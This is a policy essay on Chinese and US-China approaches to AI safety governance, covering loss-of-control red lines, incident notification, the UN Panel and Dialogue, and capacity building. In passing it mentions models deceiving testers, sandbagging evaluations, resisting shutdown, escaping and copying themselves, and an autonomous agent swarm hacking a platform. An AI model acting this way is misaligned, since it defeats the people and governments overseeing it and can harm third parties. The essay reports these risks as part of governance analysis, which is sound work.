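The same series of dialogues produced the Shanghai Consensus on loss of control in July 2025. A year later, Xi included the subject in his public message.

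### Xi Jinping's "inherent and secondary" risks

In his speech to the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also asked for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He distinguished "inherent and secondary" risks (neisheng he yansheng, 内生和衍生, roughly "arising from within" and "derived"). On this reading, a model that deceives its testers would be an inherent risk, while fraud or unemployment resulting from AI use would be secondary.

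Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, sees the distinction as a possible sign that Xi is worried about safety flaws in how models are designed. In the DigiChina forum on the speech, she calls it his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January he had given a similar warning about future technologies in general.

Arcesati is not convinced, however, that Chinese leaders share the concerns of international AI safety researchers. The day before the speech, the party's top theory journal published an essay that seemed to define human control more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power. The difference matters for any joint agreement. If a hospital's doctors can no longer make a diagnosis without AI, people have lost control in the broader sense, but no test of the model would reveal the problem because the AI works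 perfectly.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Xi gave safety a prominent place in the speech, whereas leaders used to mention it last or only perfunctorily. Lu attributes the change to the progress of Chinese models. When they lagged, Chinese leaders could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, China needs to show foreign governments and customers that it shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic", and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

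Lu's explanation would hold even if Arcesati's doubts were correct, since leaders can have good diplomatic reasons to talk about a danger they understand differently from their audience. Arcesati suggests watching whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or to tighter control of the industry. For example, research into why models resist shutdown would be much better evidence of concern about inherent risks than another set of content rules.

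### Shared thresholds and testing

To share a risk threshold, governments would have to exchange definitions of dangerous capabilities and the test results that show whether a model has them, but not the model itself. Under the Venice plan, national authorities would check the developers, and the international body would eventually audit national safety regulations.

The wording of the red lines is already a problem. Industry reports described by TC260 suggest that some existing models would already cross a red line that covered every system capable of deceiving its creators. A usable threshold would have to specify the kind of deception, how to test for it and how often a model may fail the test. Each government will also be tempted to prefer a definition that its rival's models would violate before its own.

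Dong, the CISS scholar who called the international consensus on AI risk only apparent, thinks this contest is unavoidable. *AI's greatest risk* (2025), the Inquirer's reprint of the same article, describes "AI safety is a global public good" as China's way of defining the danger, in competition with American talk of existential risk and European talk of ethics. That is unusually frank for a scholar at an institute that serves Chinese foreign policy. Dong rejects a single global framework and proposes "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try different approaches and see what works.

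That would suit rules on bias or labelling, because a country that chose badly would mostly hurt itself. It would work poorly for loss of control, where one failed experiment could harm everyone, so countries would still need common minimum rules. Dong also overstates how far AI risk is socially constructed. Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen does not depend on how governments describe the danger, though they may argue about which dangers deserve most attention.

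Joint testing requires more openness than shared thresholds do. The Venice scientists want independent auditors to have access to a developer's staff, systems and records, and they want countries to recognise each other's safety frameworks. Distrust makes such access hard to imagine between the United States and China, because a company that suspects theft is unlikely to open its records to inspectors from the other side. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to take the output of American models, a practice known as distillation. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China called the accusation groundless.

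The scientists hope to avoid this problem with verification methods that confirm a test result without revealing secrets, perhaps using mechanisms built into AI chips. In the meantime, governments could begin by sharing technical information that isn't sensitive, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Test methods might qualify, but if a model deliberately performs badly to hide an ability, two countries that use the same test may both miss it.

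### Early warning and emergency response

Early warning depends on knowing how quickly capabilities are rising. Governments would have to share test scores over time, reports of near misses, and declarations of large training runs. Suppose the red line is a model that can complete all ten steps of an attack without help, and the warning threshold is seven steps. Once a model reaches the threshold, governments have a year to act if models gain one step every four months, but three weeks if AI begins to improve itself and gains a step every week.

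Xue's worry about self-improvement is therefore also about warning time, especially as he thinks lawmaking has to be slow and careful. Governments could gain time by lowering the warning threshold to four steps, but they would get more false alarms and might start to ignore warnings. Each government could check its own developers' figures, but checking another country's declarations would require the verification methods that the Venice scientists want to fund. Secrecy is another obstacle, because declaring a training run shows a rival how far the project has progressed.

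In an emergency, governments would need to know which system is out of control, where copies of it are running and how to stop them. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". If the system runs on a company's own servers, only the company or a government with authority over it can lawfully shut it down. A joint emergency plan would therefore consist largely of promises by each state to use its own national powers. Foreign observers could watch an exercise to check that these powers work, but could do little in the first hours of a real crisis.

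No one can shut down an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the emergency response would have to protect the likely targets, for example by repairing vulnerable software and warning hospitals. Even where a government can stop a system, it may hesitate to switch off its country's best model while a rival's keeps running. That decision would be easier if both countries had accepted a plan beforehand and each had promised not to exploit the other's shutdown, although neither could be sure that the other would keep the promise.

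### Incident notification and the US-China talks

China and the United States have formally agreed to build only one of these instruments, a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their first official AI dialogue, in May 2024, produced no major agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. More than two years passed without another, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds remarkable given the growing number of incidents.

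Donald Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks in May 2026, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington did not issue a matching statement at first, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats as telling. Quartz (2026) reported that China wanted technical engagement on AI rather than political talks.

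The meeting planned for September took place in New York on the 20th, between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The AI discussions were part of broader economic and trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent announced that the two countries now had an AI dialogue and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. In Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), Bessent is reported as wanting more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world".

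Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the channel later that week. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and stated that both sides had agreed to use that term. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and the Chinese State Council's English version still uses "AI".

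To be useful, a notification would have to identify the system involved, what it had done, whether a person had ordered it and whether the system was still running. Even if the receiving government could not verify the message, an early one could help prevent that government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at CISS, told Lim and Kok that the channel requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. He recommends designated contacts, a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures, which are modest proposals but far more specific than an appeal to a shared future.

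The classification matters in cases like that of July 2026, when a swarm of 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, the platform on which developers share Qwen and many other Chinese models. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing. An American company's system had attacked a service that matters to Chinese developers, but the harm to China's national security was far from obvious. Bessent later named runaway agents among the risks the two countries should discuss, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. But EconoTimes found that by 17 November neither government had published a definition of a reportable incident, named the people who would staff the channel or explained what should follow an alert.

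Governments may also learn of an incident late, because the developer usually knows first and companies have no announced role in the channel. Past hotlines are another reason for caution. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. From the two countries' military maritime talks, they argue that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them.

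The next AI meeting was due in November. Bessent expected it to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions, neither of which appeared in China's public summary. As of 17 November the governments had announced no separate date, and it is unclear whether officials held the exchange around that week's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. At the summit, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026). Xi called on China and the United States to coordinate on AI safety and keep people in charge of the technology, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

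Xue's low expectations of the United States proved partly wrong when Washington proposed the notification system about seven weeks after his interview, but Trump's speech in Shenzhen supports them on global rules. The American position is fairly consistent. The government will discuss emergencies with its main rival but does not want international regulation of the kind the Venice scientists propose. The channel is also strictly bilateral, so a hospital in Kenya or Brazil that depends on an American or Chinese model would have no right to a warning.

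## The case for putting the United Nations at the centre

Chinese scholars usually argue that the United Nations should be the "main channel" (zhu qudao, 主渠道) for governing AI. They reason that everybody is exposed to the risks of AI, and that those exposed to a risk should have a say in how others manage it. Patients whose hospital relies on a foreign AI model, for example, may suffer if the model fails, but they have no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing. Because only the UN includes every state, these scholars conclude that governments should do their main work on AI there.

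The public-good framing supports the claim about exposure, because every country has a stake in a catastrophe when none can be excluded from its effects. The shared-future doctrine supports the claim about having a say, because it holds that states should settle common problems by consultation as equals. The claim about the UN is a fact about its membership, and neither framing adds to it.

Economic reasoning about public goods does not by itself justify putting the UN at the centre. Restraint at the frontier depends on only a few countries, so an economist might well recommend a small agreement among them. The looser Chinese usage, in which AI itself is the public good, supports a central role for the UN more easily, because a body that includes every country is a natural place to discuss sharing AI with all of them. For catastrophic risk, though, the case for the UN rests mostly on the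 idea that people exposed to the risk deserve a say.

Having a say can mean being heard, voting or being able to block a decision. Fairness to those at risk clearly supports a hearing and perhaps a vote. It doesn't justify consensus decision-making, which gives every government a veto, including those whose companies create the danger.

### What Jiang and Jiang mean by "main channel"

Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji, both of Fudan University, make the fullest Chinese case for a central UN role in *The United Nations as the "Main Channel" for Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). They want the UN to connect separate mechanisms, align norms and provide public guarantees, with active cooperation from everyone else. They explain in a footnote that "main channel" does not mean exclusive control. In their scheme, a main channel has less regulatory authority than a "leader" but does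 more than a technical coordinator.

This modest definition avoids the obvious objection that the UN could never regulate the world's AI companies, but it also makes the word "main" harder to justify. If a few governments agree elsewhere on what frontier developers may build, the UN could still align norms and include everyone, but the most important decisions about catastrophic risk would be made outside it.

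Jiang and Jiang credit the UN with providing platforms, norms and capacity building. Their evidence for the platforms mostly measures activity. In July 2025 the UN counted 729 AI projects across 53 of its bodies, 79 per cent more than a year earlier. On norms, they count more than 50 UN documents that bear on AI, including General Assembly resolutions, health guidance and technical standards. The 2024 convention against cybercrime is legally binding, but it covers crime, not the safety of AI models. They concede that the UN has yet to produce an AI-specific norm that clearly differs from what others already advocate.

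Jiang and Jiang do show that non-binding rules can influence governments and courts. Tanzania used the 2021 ethics guidelines of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, to shape its national AI strategy, and Colombia's Constitutional Court cited them when it ruled on judges' use of generative AI. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations lists them among the sources for its own guide. In these cases, governments and a court adopted advice that suited their own needs. Eight companies, including Microsoft and Lenovo, also promised UNESCO in 2024 to follow the guidelines, but Jiang and Jiang give no example of a developer that held back a profitable model because of them.

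For capacity building, they cite a 2024 General Assembly resolution that China proposed and UNESCO's assessments of how ready countries are for AI. UNESCO has completed, started or planned assessments in nearly a hundred countries, which gives it a wider reach than any club of rich states.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's two newest AI bodies are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly's resolution of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, is the basis for both.

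The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They are to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution does not empower them to demand information from a company, inspect a laboratory or test an unreleased model.

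The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties, held alongside an existing UN conference for up to two days. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. The co-chairs of the 2027 session will also consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas". These consultations will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, but no part of the process is binding on states.

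Both bodies must get their staff support from existing UN resources, topped up by voluntary donations. The General Assembly will decide whether to extend their mandates at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. Their remit excludes all military uses of AI. If a government lost control of a system in a military laboratory, the Panel could not examine the case, though the danger to civilians might be the same as from a civilian system.

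The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres said it gave every country "a seat at the table" for the first time, according to the ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, 163 of the UN's 193 members sent delegations, and more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations attended.

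The Panel presented its first report there. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the Panel found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can take on doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. It also warned that by the time policymakers have the clear evidence they need, it may be too late to act. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

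That restraint is sensible for a scientific body whose members come from rival countries. It leaves the Dialogue to decide what to do. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the Dialogue's co-chairs found growing agreement. Governments and other participants broadly agreed that AI holds promise if people weigh its risks, that large gaps between countries persist, that human rights and children need protection, and that nobody can govern AI alone. The list includes no threshold, no duty to report accidents and no limit on what developers may build.

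In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) call the Dialogue a rare opportunity while other routes to cooperation are closing. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in which experts were divided. Some saw the first real chance for developing countries to shape the direction of AI governance, while others found the talks too abstract.

### From a "central" to an "important" role

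China calls for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance, but governments have agreed to a lesser role. Xu Peixi of the Communication University of China traces how the wording changed across drafts of the Global Digital Compact in *The Dual Tracks of International AI Governance Debates under the UN Framework*, an article in the first issue of Fudan's journal. The first draft, in April 2024, recognised the UN's "central role" in supporting AI governance. The role became "vital" in May, "critical" in June and only "important" from July onwards.

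Xu explains the change as a compromise between the United States, which wanted the UN to have little or no role, and developing countries, which wanted it to lead. Governments rejected two drafts at the last stage, when a text passes automatically unless somebody objects within 72 hours. Australia and others objected to the July draft over data flows and AI. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, then objected to the next draft because they found its language on human rights too broad. The Dialogue's co-chairs later called the UN a "distinctive convening platform", a phrase that avoids the dispute over whether it should lead.

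The UN's talks on autonomous weapons are separate and much older. States began them in 2013 under a convention on inhumane conventional weapons. In 2019 they agreed on eleven principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. When Xu wrote, the talks were in their thirteenth year and had not produced a treaty. Many weaker states and campaign groups want a ban, while military powers fear losing an advantage. Xu concludes that strong rules will depend mainly on the will of the United States, Russia and China, and on whether a catastrophe happens first.

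Universal talks can take so long because each government supports the rules that restrict its own forces least, and China's own position on these weapons is an example. China proposes to ban only "unacceptable" systems, which would be lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, a lethal and fully autonomous weapon with an off switch would still be allowed. Xu calls China's approach balanced and does not discuss this loophole. The United States argues that existing law is enough and that smarter weapons can spare civilians.

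The two tracks also leave a gap between them. The same model may write software for a hospital and look for weaknesses in an enemy's network, but UN officials have to treat these uses as separate subjects.

### The weaknesses that Chinese scholars admit

Jiang and Jiang acknowledge the UN's failings. They write that many UN offices share responsibility for AI but none is in overall charge, so they duplicate work and may end up competing. Most of the UN's tools for AI are voluntary, so it is unclear whether anyone carries them out. Nobody has settled how older binding treaties, such as the ban on biological weapons, apply to AI. Because agreement among so many members requires avoiding sensitive subjects, the UN may reach only a "minimum" consensus that holds back more serious work.

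They then describe outside pressures. They say governments racing for technological advantage may relax their rules, and cite the European Union's recent turn towards simpler regulation as an example. Rivalry over rules is splitting countries into camps. Bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, started earlier, work faster and have members who agree more. Some governments may lose interest in the UN's slower process.

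Jiang Tianjiao wrote a simpler article for foreign readers a few months earlier. *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* (Jiang, 2025), published in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, criticises fragmented mechanisms but not the UN's own overlapping offices. The academic version is the better guide to what informed Chinese scholars think of the UN, since praise for the UN's role is standard in official texts and criticism of how it is organised is not.

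Jiang and Jiang are not as candid about China. They give their country the roles of promoting ideas, setting an example through practical projects and sharing open-source AI, and they contrast American "hegemony" with Chinese sharing. Their main evidence for the claim that the world views China's role favourably is the attention one Chinese initiative received from foreign media and a think tank. Their list of bodies outside the UN that compete for governments' attention omits WAICO, which China had proposed almost ten months before the article appeared. They also advise the UN to improve its mechanisms, adapt its policies to different countries and coordinate better, but they don't explain how.

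Li Yan of CICIR looks for the causes of such failures in *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the lead article in Fudan's new journal. Li describes four "paradoxes", which are really trade-offs:

- Strict safety rules protect the public but may slow innovation, so a country that adopts them fears falling behind.
- AI's risks cross borders and call for joint action, but governments, companies and citizens want different things from it.
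- States have good reason to protect national security, yet they can do so in ways that harm everybody else. Li's example is the US Department of War, which put the AI company Anthropic on a restricted list after it refused to allow its models to be used for autonomous killing and mass surveillance.
- Most countries accept principles such as fairness but interpret them differently.

The conflict between joint action and separate interests matters most for the UN. Li writes that AI's nature as a global public good is in "sharp conflict" with a world in which states put their national interests first. This is the free-rider problem again, and having a seat in the General Assembly does not remove a state's incentive to free-ride.

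Timing adds to the problem. Li cites the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, which holds that people cannot foresee a technology's harms while it is new, and by the time the harms are clear, the technology is no longer easy to change. The Panel makes much the same point when it warns about evidence that comes too late.

### Two countries, slow talks and closed laboratories

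The best objection to a UN-centred system comes from the Panel's own figures. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. An agreement between those two governments could therefore cover about 90 per cent of that power, compared with about 10 per cent for an agreement among the UN's other 191 members. Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, because a smaller model can also do harm and anyone can run a published one. But no rule on frontier development can work unless both leading powers accept it.

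Speed is another difficulty. The UN adopted the Global Digital Compact four years after the 2020 declaration that started the process. An annual meeting such as the Dialogue can follow rapid changes in AI but can hardly respond to them. The second Dialogue will meet in May 2027, ten months after the first. If the trend the Panel reported continues, AI agents will by then handle software tasks roughly three to six times as large as they could in July 2026.

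Universal membership also does not give anyone access to the technology. To judge whether a model is dangerous, an evaluator needs the model, the developer's test results and people who can interpret them. Tanner and colleagues report that five leading American companies have agreed to let a US government centre evaluate their models, and that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme giving federal agencies up to 30 days with a new model before release. The UN has no comparable arrangement, though diplomats from even small countries can question the Panel twice a year about published research.

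States agreed to nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the Panel's founding resolution contains no such consent. Feng Shuai and Zhang Tianyu of SIIS note that an earlier UN advisory body studied a regulator modelled on the agency.

Feng and Zhang offer a more realistic picture of the UN's place in *Research on the Role and Strategies of International Organizations*, also published in Fudan's journal. They distinguish universal bodies such as the UN, groups of states such as the G7 and OECD, and technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They think these bodies complement each other, with open forums building agreement, standard-setters and others turning it into rules, and development agencies helping countries apply those rules.

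According to Feng and Zhang, companies adopt ISO standards voluntarily because the standards make products compatible and increase customers' trust. The G7, not the UN, produced the first code of conduct for developers of frontier models, in 2023. The UN's strengths are its neutrality and its power to bring everyone together, but these matter most at the start of the process. Feng and Zhang admit that international organisations have too little power to enforce anything. Their example of UN "supervision" is an ITU resolution that sets out principles for responsible AI, which falls far short of checking developers' work.

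### The replies on legitimacy and exclusive clubs

Jiang and Jiang accept that the UN cannot monopolise authority over AI, but argue that it is still irreplaceable for finding a minimum of agreement, keeping other mechanisms consistent and ensuring that developing countries take part. This argument is persuasive, though limited. A definition of a serious AI incident, for example, would be far more useful if every country used it, and governments are more likely to accept a definition they helped to write.

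They complain that some governments divide countries by ideology and form exclusive clubs, or "small circles". In a magazine article, Jiang adds that rich countries and large companies block technology transfer and impose discriminatory standards, which leaves poorer countries dependent on others' technology and rules. The complaint about clubs has substance, because a company that wants to sell in a large market has to follow that market's rules and may then apply them everywhere, including in countries outside the club that nobody consulted.

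Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, is the sort of arrangement they have in mind. It had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. Its purpose is to secure supplies for its partners, not to represent the world.

Small groups can be open to others, however. Li Yan recommends using "small cooperation" to drive "large mechanisms", starting with a core circle of like-minded countries that share information and test models together. Others would join later. Li would keep the UN in a leading role, but the core circle would do the first practical work. It would differ from an exclusive group only if outsiders could join on fair terms.

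Another problem with Li's circle is that the countries that agree most are not necessarily those with the most dangerous systems. For catastrophic risk, the essential small group is the United States and China, two rivals that would not qualify for a circle based on existing agreement.

Li sets more demanding goals for such cooperation. Li argues that developers should immediately suspend research and deployment of any model that offers a credible path to mass deaths, the collapse of critical infrastructure or a threat to human existence, and that outsiders should verify the facts. Less extreme warning signs would trigger closer monitoring and limits on use. Li also wants to prohibit AI from copying or improving itself without human approval. These rules would bind Chinese companies too, so Li is doing more than repeating official policy. But Li does not say who would have the authority to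 order a suspension, and the UN currently lacks it.

### The American position

The United States has not always opposed a UN role. It led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, and in August 2025 the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Security Council that the United States firmly rejected attempts by international bodies to put AI under centralised control and global governance.

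In February 2026 the United States requested a vote on the Panel's members and strongly objected to the Panel's creation, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States argued that the Panel overreached the UN's mandate, according to the news summary site Particle.news.

The General Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote "on such an important matter", the United Nations reported.

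Jiang and Jiang see American policy as an effort to preserve dominance by making American products and standards the world's default. The administration's open desire to export American AI is evidence for this. But a reasonable person could share Washington's doubts about the UN without wanting dominance. Most UN members have no frontier developer and would lose little if one were slowed down. Some governments would also be glad to use an international safety rule to justify controlling political speech, and the word anquan, which means both "safety" and "security", shows how easily the two aims can merge. American officials answer to voters and courts at home and have better access to the models than any UN body.

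The objection to central control fits some proposals better than others. China's 2023 initiative supports discussion of an international institution to govern AI, which could one day have real power. The Panel has no such power because its members may not prescribe policy, and two of them are American, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI*. Countries that vote against the Panel as a form of central control are opposing something the General Assembly did not create. Voluntary tests in Washington, meanwhile, do not give people in other countries a say, or even a right to see the results.

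The United States sent a working-level delegation to the first Dialogue, where its speaker stressed adoption, economic growth and liberty. So Washington has kept a limited presence in the UN process, though it prefers to work through partners it chooses.

### Whether "UN-centred" means state-centred

The UN is an organisation of states, but it can still give others a role. Diplomats distinguish "multilateral" governance, in which governments decide, from "multi-stakeholder" governance, in which companies, engineers and civil society take part on more equal terms. Li Yan describes a shift from multi-stakeholder to multilateral-led processes and counts it as progress. Under Li's approach, governments set the rules, but companies have the primary responsibility for building safety into their products, and civil society is responsible for ethical oversight and public education.

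Jiang and Jiang are more welcoming to companies and campaign groups. They describe at length how these organisations commented on UN texts, joined advisory bodies and ran training programmes. But most of this work supports a process that the UN has already designed, and Jiang and Jiang do not consider what should happen if a campaign group accuses a member state of abuse.

The Dialogue mixes the two models. Any relevant party may attend and contribute, and the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the first session. But the "common understandings" planned for 2027 will come from consultations among governments, with other participants' contributions as one input. Companies also have a form of access to heads of state that civil society groups lack. The ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission brings heads of state and UN agencies together with executives from firms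 such as Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

Companies need some role in the system because they hold the models and test results. Giving them an equal vote would be a mistake, since they would help decide the limits on their own products. Independent researchers and campaigners matter more as a source of warnings, and a state-centred UN that admits them only when governments approve would lose much of that benefit.

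The choice also seems to affect which problems come first. Tanner and colleagues report that, in the submissions before the Geneva session, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. If governments do the drafting, the UN will probably agree on help with computing and skills well before it agrees on limits for frontier developers.

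## Capacity building for developing countries as a safety measure

Several Chinese scholars see capacity building and safety as closely connected, though the two may compete for attention at the UN. Capacity building means help with skills, computing, data, models and regulation, so that a country can use and govern AI itself. These scholars argue that such help also protects other countries, because a country that cannot govern AI is a weak link in global safety.

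Chinese scholars usually make the safety argument for capacity building alongside one about justice, which holds that it is wrong for some countries to have AI while others go without. The two arguments support different kinds of aid. Suppose a donor can afford only one project, either in a very poor country where few people are online or in a middle-income country with large data centres and a busy trade in online fraud. A donor concerned with justice would choose the poor country, and would probably fund a project that brings useful AI to its clinics and schools. A donor concerned with safety would choose the middle-income country and fund police investigators and people who can test a model. A donor who cites both arguments without separating them can justify whichever project is more convenient.

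### The case from justice

Yao Xu's team at CGAIG, Fudan's AI governance centre, includes Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji, who argued for the UN as "main channel". *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026) reports that 93 per cent of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2023, compared with 27 per cent in low-income ones. It also reports that about a third of each year's computer science graduates in Africa leave to work in rich countries.

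Their best example is the price of using a model. Companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text. An English word is typically one token, but a model may split a word in Thai, Swahili or Amharic into several, or even more than ten, because its training data included so little text in those languages. A business that works in Swahili can therefore pay several times as much as an American one for the same content. Only about 1,500 of the world's 7,000 languages have enough digital text to train a model on.

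The UN Secretary-General (2025) warned, in a report on financing AI capacity building, that without deliberate help many countries may only consume or supply resources for technology that others design. Cai Cuihong (2025), in *Global AI Governance*, finds that developing countries are at a structural disadvantage in making rules, setting agendas and obtaining technology. Cai presents China's approach as an alternative to Western ones, with more cooperation among developing countries and more capacity building. In English, the approach balances "development and security", while the Chinese abstract gives equal weight to security and the *right* to development (fazhan quan, 发展权). The Chinese wording is stronger because a right implies that somebody has a duty to respect it, whereas governments can adjust a balance as they like.

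Charging Swahili speakers several times as much would be unfair even if every model were perfectly safe. The argument from justice is therefore a good reason for aid, but it doesn't show that the aid makes anybody else safer.

### Victims and weak links

Zeng Yi (2024) connects capacity with safety most directly, calling safety and governance "core components" of capacity building in *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*. The essay comes from a September 2024 speech to a World Internet Conference seminar on the shared-future community in cyberspace. Zeng argues that no country can manage AI safety alone because AI runs on connected networks. He wants governments to study in advance how models might fail, including catastrophically, rather than only react to known risks.

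In the same essay, Zeng reports that countries with more advanced AI have more AI-related incidents, which suggests that most incidents begin in the leading countries. The real gap may be smaller than the figures show, because a country with nobody to record incidents will appear to have none. Even so, the figures don't support the weak-link argument that the least capable countries are the main source of danger.

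Yao and colleagues argue that unequal capabilities "amplify systemic risks" because developing countries are more likely to suffer harm when they lack the means to detect or respond to deepfakes, data leaks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. That harm makes helping these countries a matter of justice, but they would be weak links only if they also passed the danger on to others. Yao and colleagues describe one way this could happen, the "regulatory flight" that Blomquist and colleagues also warned of, and add that companies may send users' data to places with little privacy protection.

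### Dangers that spread from weaker countries

The weak-link argument works well for the misuse of models that anyone can obtain. A criminal group can download an open-weight model in a country whose police have no one trained to investigate, then use it against a hospital on another continent. The hospital's government can do little unless officials in the first country can help. Better policing in one country may move the criminals to another, so the training has to reach many countries before everyone is safer.

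Chemical weapons are a similar case. Yao and colleagues write that researchers altered a medical AI system in 2022 and that it proposed 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents within hours. Making such a weapon still requires materials and equipment, and the officials best placed to notice a suspicious purchase could be in any country.

The argument also applies to countries with weak incident response. Yao and colleagues report that in the first month of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, an AI model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, faster than people could repair them. A country with few technicians will take longer to repair its computers, and attackers can use those computers to reach targets elsewhere. A trained response team that answers foreign requests for help therefore benefits other countries too.

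Capacity building is less useful for preventing loss of control at a frontier laboratory, because hardly any recipients of aid have one. By the count that Yao and colleagues cite, American institutions released 40 notable AI models in 2024, Chinese institutions 15 and European institutions 3. Training a thousand officials in Africa and Latin America would do almost nothing to stop a developer in California or Hangzhou from losing control of a system.

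A few recipients matter more because they host large data centres. Alibaba has opened a second one in Dubai, and Tencent plans to spend over $150 million on cloud infrastructure in Saudi Arabia. If an AI system escaped and copied itself to computers there, the host country would need people who could find the copies and shut them down. Their skills would help contain such an accident but would not prevent it.

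Capacity could also help indirectly. A health ministry with its own evaluators could refuse to buy a model that failed their tests, and if enough customers did the same, they might persuade the developer to be more careful. But this only works if the developer wants their business, and it comes too late if the danger arises before the model goes on sale.

Yao and colleagues seem to accept this division in practice. They want "red lines" for what they consider the worst risks, including loss of control of highly autonomous systems and AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, and would enforce the lines by tracing incidents and assigning responsibility. They discuss capacity building mainly under cooperation between rich and poor countries.

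### When use grows faster than oversight

Aid can also increase the danger. Suppose a country runs 100 AI systems in its hospitals and public offices, and five of them cause a serious incident each year. A donor helps it expand to 1,000 systems and trains its regulators well enough to halve the rate of incidents. The country now has 25 serious incidents a year. To keep the number at five, the regulators would have had to cut the rate by 90%.

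The systems added to the original 100 may well be worth it, for example if they help doctors catch thousands of cancers early. But that benefit comes from access to AI. Aid counts as a safety measure only if it improves oversight at least as fast as it expands use, or concentrates on skills such as incident response that add little danger of their own.

Chinese priorities seem to be shifting towards the use of AI. Yao and colleagues write that safety remains a "bottom-line issue", while capacity building, industrial applications and access to technology are becoming more prominent. They call this a new stage of "equal emphasis on development and security". In the Chinese text, though, they advise China to put development explicitly at the core of AI governance and to avoid letting security concerns dominate it. Governments would then spend their time and money on development, within limits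 set by safety. That could work if somebody enforced the limits, but nobody yet has the authority to do so internationally.

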